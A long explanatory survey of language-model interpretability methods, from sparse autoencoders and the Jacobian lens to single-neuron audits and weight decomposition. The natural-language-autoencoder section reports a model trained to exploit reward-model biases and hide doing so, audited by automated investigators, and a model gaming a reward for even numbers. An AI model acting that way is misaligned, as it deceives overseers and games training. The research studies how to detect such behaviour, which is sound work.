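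Splitting makes sense if related features have similar directions. Suppose the directions for letters and digits are 20 degrees apart. A single direction halfway between them is 10 degrees from each, and using it for both leaves a squared error of only sin² 10°, or 3%. A small autoencoder loses little by merging them and can use the freed feature for something else, while a large one has enough features to represent them separately. Bricken and colleagues found that similar features have small angles between them. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features which small autoencoders summarise.

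The summary is not always simple, however, because some features merged as well as split as the autoencoders grew, so the features do not form a tree from general to specific. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing was replaced by narrower ones, including one for "the" in texts on machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Each label can be correct for its own autoencoder, but the claim that a network has "a base64 direction" is incomplete unless it specifies how finely the autoencoder divides the activations.

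### The test on random transformers

Strong evidence against the usual way of judging these features comes from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of these models with random weights. The first replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, the second kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and the third used the models as they were before any training.

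For each autoencoder, they had a language model label 100 randomly chosen features. The model then received passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to rate whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. But the scores fell almost to chance in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that two occurrences of "file" had unrelated vectors.

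The control suggests how a random transformer can do so well. Its weights are meaningless, but they are the same for every input, so each word still affects the activations in a recognisable way. An autoencoder can find a direction for "file", a language model can label it "the word file", and the label will predict the feature's activity almost perfectly. The label is correct, but it describes something already in the text that the transformer only passed on.

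A high score therefore shows that a label describes what a feature responds to, but not that the network learned the feature in training or uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks.

In the same experiments, Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random transformers that the scores don't measure. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained transformers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer,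 they found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and could make little sense of the others.

This result also doesn't weaken the evidence from features' effects. A random transformer's predictions are worthless, so no feature in it could make base64 more likely after base64. When a feature in a trained transformer has the effect we would expect from its label, the match can't come from the text alone. Heap and colleagues accept that some features clearly reflect learned computation, but their result shows that a high average score isn't enough to infer that most features do. Researchers have kept using sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool.

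### The Jacobian lens

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder first find directions and then label them, mostly by looking at the inputs that activate them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with the labels, which are the tokens in a model's vocabulary. For each token, their Jacobian lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text.

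An older method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works in late layers but gives mostly nonsense earlier on, because the same content can lie in different directions at different depths. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of direction by measuring how the remaining layers transform a small change to the residual stream.

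Suppose that adding 0.01 to one number in the stream at layer 20 raises some number in the final stream by 0.03 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another. The ratios are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The lens consists of such averages for every pair of numbers, arranged in a matrix J. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts and, within each prompt, over the position of the nudge and all the positions from there on. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final steps:

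lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the final matrix, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many contexts is essential, because the effect of a nudge on a single prompt also depends on what the model is doing with that prompt. The average shows what a direction tends to make the model output.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high at middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced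 the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might contain some "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions representing the answers. This worked only at later layers, while swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier. We would expect this order if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens likewise showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths.

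Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. The Jacobian lens found known intermediate concepts best on all six sets of prompts. The tuned lens predicted the next token best, but for that reason it tended to show the answer and miss the steps that led to it.

The model doesn't always use a word that appears in the readout. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that keeps the text in Spanish must therefore be available in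 some other form.

Most of the activation lies outside what the lens reads. At any point, about 25 lens directions are active above chance, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for whole concepts by recording activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. Only 6–7% of the variance of such a vector lay along a few lens directions. When they swapped only that part for the matching part of another concept's vector, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. So the lens finds the part of a concept's representation that matters for talking about it, but these results don't show what the rest is for.

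The lens also lacks directions for concepts longer than one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A readout such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing of this kind to read.

### Natural language autoencoders

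Whole sentences could express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models to translate an activation vector into text and back. Both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activation vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the original vector, and makes the reconstructor more accurate at rebuilding it.

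This goal doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on another model's summaries of passages, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its earlier way of writing. They measured success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is a perfect copy. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

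The two models could have learned a code that carried the information in the choice of words or the order of points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made the copies only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning.

They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the model's behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it usually ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common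 endings were "mouse" and "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some lines were odd.

The edited text contained the new rhyme, "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. The edit had changed something about the reward, not just the probability of a word it mentioned.

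Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Many are false, and further training did not make them more accurate. For example, a description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Removing a true claim usually damaged the copy more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

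The method has still led to discoveries that its users could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't assume that meanings lie in directions, since the verbaliser can respond to any property of the vector. But nobody can tell which part of the vector led to a given sentence, or whether the verbaliser added something of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to a model whose training had included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit those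 biases and hide that it was doing so. Automated investigators given the verbaliser's descriptions could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too, and the name could have come from its own weights instead of the activation it was describing.

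## The view that single neurons have meanings

An investigator who reads an activation vector with a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder first has to train further networks, which may add things to the readings. Reading a neuron requires no further training, because the network under study already computes the neuron's activation and anyone can print the exact number. On the view that single neurons have meanings, neurons are also the right parts to interpret, and we explain a neuron by its response condition, the description of the inputs that make it active.

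A description of when a neuron is active explains the neuron only if it also holds for inputs that weren't used to write it. "Active on passages about Colorado" implies that the neuron will be active on tomorrow's news from Denver and inactive on a bread recipe. If the neuron is also active on passages about Utah, the description is at best incomplete.

By 2023 much of the field had concluded that most neurons have no short description of this kind. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

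### Two discouraging audits

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used sparse autoencoders because they did not consider the neuron "a natural unit for human understanding". A rater scored neurons from their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning that for at least half of them the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron responded to.

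The other audit came from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used language models to describe another language model's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

### One main job for each pole

Cammarata's own estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is very different. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

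A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Suppose a neuron has strong positive activations on French cooking and strong negative ones on tax law. Each pole has one job, but the neuron would count as polysemantic in an audit that used a single description for the whole neuron. Treating the poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the stream, but it raises the score. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

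The figures from 2023 and 2026 therefore differ because the models are newer, the tools are better, and the standard is different. Unless someone audits the same neurons by both standards, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends what it responds to in small steps, each related to the one before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find no obvious connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

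According to superposition, a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons because it has too few neurons to give each feature its own. If so, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, and we learn little from the one we find. But if neurons grow in related steps, we can trace how the grouping developed. Cammarata says that neurons have grown this way wherever he has watched them during training, including the least legible ones he could find in an old image classifier.

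But the whole chain isn't a single function just because each step is related to the next. Enough small steps could connect almost any two topics, and an investigator who expects a relation will usually find one. The history also doesn't help someone who is monitoring a model and sees only that the neuron is active, because they still can't tell whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

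Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Closely related idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron is strongly active on Donald Trump and weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and steam engines. Each of these neurons would have one job if only strong activations counted, but several related jobs if all activations did. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he says these samples were small.

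Tools can also make a neuron appear to have unrelated functions. In many of the cases where the *Titanic* neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. The condition a neuron responds to may therefore involve the text that comes next as well as the text before it.

### Cars, cats and dogs

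Much of the case against single neurons having meanings came from InceptionV1, the early image classifier with the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape that both share. This claim is better than "cats and cars are somehow related" because we can test it. If it is right, the neuron should respond to other V shapes, and less to a cat's face with the V edited out.

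Another example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons that carry out a task together, that Chris Olah and Cammarata found in 2019. It was the original example of superposition. A neuron for cars in one layer seemed to feed a set of dog neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

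In principle, a later neuron can detect cars even if all its inputs are "dog" neurons. If a car raises three dog neurons to 1 each, and the later neuron adds their activations and a bias of −2, the sum is 1 for a car and −1 for a dog that activates only one of the three. But when Cammarata looked at the circuit again, he found that no later neuron uses the combination. Without such a neuron, there is no reason to think the network stored "car" there for later use. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes an important example of superposition, though superposition does occur in small networks trained on made-up features.

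Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but used newer architectural improvements developed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since he had added no neurons, this result suggests that a shortage of neurons was not what had made the original ones hard to interpret.

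However, an image classifier is a favourable case for this view. InceptionV1 has 1,000 classes and about as many neurons in its last layer, so there is an obvious candidate for what each neuron could represent. A language model has no such list of classes. Stronger evidence comes from Cammarata, who trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In smaller versions, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger ones different neurons respond to different kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, a shortage of neurons should instead have made unrelated things share them.

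### How much the weak activations matter

If a neuron's meaning is clear only when it is strongly active, it matters how much the network uses the neuron's weaker activations. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts. A router sends each token to a few of the experts, and one shared expert processes every token.

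For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2 nats, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. This means that most neurons do little on any particular token, but not that 92.2% of neurons are useless, because the weakest neurons differ from token to token.

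A small average increase in loss can come from large increases on a few tokens. If the whole increase of 0.058 nats fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats, and the probability of the correct token would be about 330 times lower. A monitor who ignored weak activations might then miss something important in rare cases.

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The descriptions of these neurons also work best in those ranges. This helps the single-neuron view, because the activations we can describe are mostly the ones the model depends on.

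The most detailed published rebuttal so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns this claim. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9%, across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% of about 37,000 neurons to 21.5% of about 1.3 million. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

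| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model would need more than three days to check them all for a single token.

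The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, which is 7.8%, but about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss. Activity in this model is still quite sparse, but less so than the 92.2% implies.

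Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. A neuron that responds to any plural noun would look like a "cats" neuron if the router sent its expert only texts about pets. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

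### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways, some much harder than others.

In the easiest test, a language model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is fairly easy because few random passages come close to the neuron's subject. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American geography" might do almost as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a harder test.

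High accuracy in such a test also doesn't guarantee that a description is reliable in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the language model misclassifies 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Out of 100,000 passages, the model correctly picks out 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, but it also picks out 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions are correct.

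Tigges and colleagues next simulated the neuron. They used the description to estimate its activation on each token and replaced the real values with these estimates. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and in the range of strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could lower it by 0.008, the simulated neuron would lower it by about 0.006.

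This is better evidence than the 95%, because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses. The experiments on random transformers showed that a label can predict activity well even in a network that never learned anything. But a description could not repair a trained model's predictions if the neuron had no effect on them.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A false description would be unlikely to lead to such text. The test shows that the described inputs activate the neurons, but other inputs might activate them too.

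A neuron's other triggers can be hard to find. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons have only one mode or one that is far more important than the others, but they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If tornadoes caused 1% of that neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 50 strong activations would miss them 60% of the time. In a collection of weather reports, the same neuron might look like a tornado neuron with a rare mode for Colorado.

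A response condition therefore depends on the texts in which the investigator looked for it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that this matters most for safety. Researchers originally tried to reverse-engineer language models partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which are likely to be missing from the texts used to describe the neurons. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose architecture is secret.

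### Circuits built from neurons

Keeping a model's overall loss low may require hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a particular choice can depend on far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They looked for the neurons responsible as follows:

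1. Run the model on "The parents" and on "The parent", and record how much each neuron's activation differs.
2. Estimate how much a small change in each neuron would affect the gap between the scores for "are" and "is".
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the neuron's attribution score. If its activations were 2.0 and 0.5, and each extra unit of activation widens the gap by 0.4, the attribution score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.
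4. Average these scores over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the neurons with the highest averages.
5. On 40 new pairs, set all the other neurons to their average activations and see whether the model still prefers the right verb.

They judged each circuit by two measures, faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If we instead set only the circuit's neurons to their averages and the gap falls to 0.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Despite the name, a lower completeness is better, because it means the rest of the network cannot do the task without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

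In a model with 458,752 neurons, about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits of neurons were also as small as circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured the features. One was that researchers had compared them with the numbers an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of with its neurons' activations. Circuits made from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. We would expect this if single neurons matter, because a fixed function acts on each neuron separately but not on each number in the layer's output.

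The other reason was how Arora and colleagues estimated effects in step 2. The usual method averages over several points between the two activations and is noisy in deep networks. They instead replaced each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on that input. They used this simplified network only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

These results undermine one argument for learned features, that they give much simpler circuits. Neurons also represent the activation exactly, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves some of it unexplained. But the experiment measured how many neurons take part in a task, and 200 could be enough even if nobody could describe what any of them responds to. The sentences also followed only four templates.

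In another experiment, Arora and colleagues studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small sets of neurons that carried out particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This comes closer to showing that the parts have meanings, although each meaning belonged to a set of neurons and not necessarily to each neuron in it.

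### What a neuron writes

A response condition describes only what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap also asked what the neuron contributes when it is active. Since its output vector never changes, its effect on the residual stream may be simple even if varied inputs activate it. They used the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read output vectors as lists of tokens.

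The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author shows why the sign of the activation matters. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, and in this model the gate turns a sum z into z/(1 + e^(−z)). If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, the gate gives 2.86 and the activation is −5.72. If the gate's sum is −3 instead, the gate is almost closed and gives −0.14, so the activation is only 0.28. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative. The neuron therefore subtracts its output vector, so the vector in the weights has to be reversed to show the neuron's effect.

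Reading outputs also prevents mistakes like that of the investigator who mislabelled the "review" neuron. But it cannot replace the response condition, because we can see from the output that the neuron adds "John" without knowing whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case is a single occasion, so a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would never be counted as adding two at once. The result, like Cammarata's percentages, also depends on what counts as unrelated, though a short list of tokens is less open to interpretation than a varied collection of passages.

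The lens may also miss part of what a neuron writes, because most of the variation in the residual stream lies outside the lens's directions. An output that looks like a single concept could therefore also contain information that affects later layers without making any particular word more likely.

Another objection to interpreting neurons was that the representation of a concept can change from one layer to the next. If it changed completely, a vector that means "John" at layer 28 might mean something else at layer 15, and we would need a separate dictionary for each layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The failure of the logit lens in early layers suggested that directions change with depth. These results can both be true if the meaning is only approximately stable, or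 if the early layers are the exception.

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models store facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so they agree with the holists that facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several paths that a person can interpret. This weakens the inference that Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew from their network of propositions. A fact may have no single location and still consist of parts with their own meanings, like the units for nationality and generation in Hinton's family-tree network.

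*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their triggers and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors could also steer a model. Descriptions of a neuron's triggers and outputs are therefore accurate enough to pick out useful neurons, but a single neuron rarely captures everything a person means by "harmful".

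### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's essay had an unusually large audience for work of this kind. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

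Other experts were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the picture. Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks after these comments, which weakens the charge that the view rests on a hunch. Potts's other criticism still applies, because describing one neuron does not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

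Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a much lower figure, as *Media Monitor* also reports. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. We can know that a neuron responds to Colorado without knowing how earlier neurons detect Colorado or what later ones do with the information. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

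The 90% estimate still comes only from Cammarata's preliminary audits. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it.

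## The view that meaning lies in components of the weight matrices

A network applies the same weights to every input, and its activations are the results for one input. This is a reason to interpret the weights when trying to explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer. O'Brien and Opie argued this for small networks that named colours. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues make the same case for language models. They object that a transcoder, which imitates a layer with a wider layer of a different design, can compute things that the original layer could not. A person who finds an interesting feature in the transcoder also still doesn't know which of the model's own weights to change.

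Single weights are poor units to interpret because each one is involved in many associations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction. They assume that a network doesn't use all its parts on every input. For example, a subcomponent does nothing when the activations are orthogonal to the direction it reads from.

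### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose the matrix W has the rows (4, −2) and (1, 3). It turns the input (2, 2) into (4, 8), because 4 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

We can write W as a sum of two subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ

Here V₁ = (1, 1) and V₂ = (1, −1) are the directions the subcomponents read from, and U₁ = (1, 2) and U₂ = (3, −1) are the directions they write to. UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which means we get it by multiplying every number in U by every number in V.

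| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| U₁V₁ᵀ | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| U₂V₂ᵀ | (3, −3) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum, W | (4, −2) | (1, 3) |

A subcomponent multiplies each entry of its input by the matching entry of V and adds the products, the same calculation used for feature directions. It then outputs U multiplied by that sum.

| Input | Amount read along V₁ | Amount read along V₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
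| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4U₁ = (4, 8) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2U₂ = (6, −2) |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4U₁ + 2U₂ = (10, 6) |

The input (2, 2) uses only U₁V₁ᵀ, so we could delete U₂V₂ᵀ without changing the output.

We could also split W by its columns. One piece would multiply the first input number by (4, 1), and the other would multiply the second by (−2, 3). If the inputs are the activations of two neurons, the columns are the neurons' output vectors, so the single-neuron view is one way of splitting the matrix. This split is just as exact as the first, but the input (2, 2) now needs both pieces. The first split needs only one piece for any input along (1, 1) or (1, −1), so it works better if most inputs lie in those directions. The split by columns works better if usually only one neuron is active. We can't tell which split is right from the four numbers in W alone, so even someone who wants to read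 the weights has to run the network on data.

### How the method finds the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It looks for subcomponents that meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
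- Each one is simple.

The words "in any combination" rule out some misleading splits. Suppose we add two subcomponents to the example that both read along (1, 1), one writing (5, 0) and the other (−5, 0). They cancel, so the total is still W, and removing both leaves the output for (2, 2) at (4, 8). But if we remove only the one that writes (−5, 0), the output becomes (24, 8). Both therefore count as needed, and a split without them is better because it needs fewer pieces.

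The procedure works as follows:

1. Give each matrix a large number of subcomponents, which can exceed its number of rows or columns. This lets the method find parts of a computation that use overlapping directions. A remainder, W minus the sum of the subcomponents, makes the total exact, and training keeps it small.
2. Train a second network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The remainder always has an importance of 0.
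3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, one with 0.3 can shrink to 30% of its size, and one with 0 can disappear.
4. Run the model with the altered matrices and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.
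5. Choose the multipliers in step 3 partly at random and partly by searching for the ones that do the most damage. This search is the "adversarial" part.
6. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the damage, while penalising high importance.

A rank-one subcomponent is fairly simple, but it can still do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one thing when the activations pointed along the direction they read from and something unrelated when the activations pointed the opposite way, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. If its importance is 1 on n tokens and 0 on the rest, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). For one subcomponent that matters on 100 tokens, this gives 666. Splitting it into two that each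 matter on a different 50 of those tokens reduces the total to 567, but if both parts matter on all 100, the total rises to 1,332. Splitting a subcomponent therefore lowers the penalty only if its parts matter on largely different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best penalty, and they say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

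### A four-layer language model

They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text and code. They gave its 24 weight matrices 38,912 subcomponents in total, but only 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, about 2%, for each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

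| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unneeded ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The needed subcomponents reproduce most of what the model does, but their loss is equivalent to that of the model after only 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and reduced the model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training.

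When each method was trained in its usual way, the subcomponents also gave a lower loss than transcoders that replaced all four MLP layers, for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. However, the comparison favoured the subcomponents because they were trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained only to match the output of each layer.

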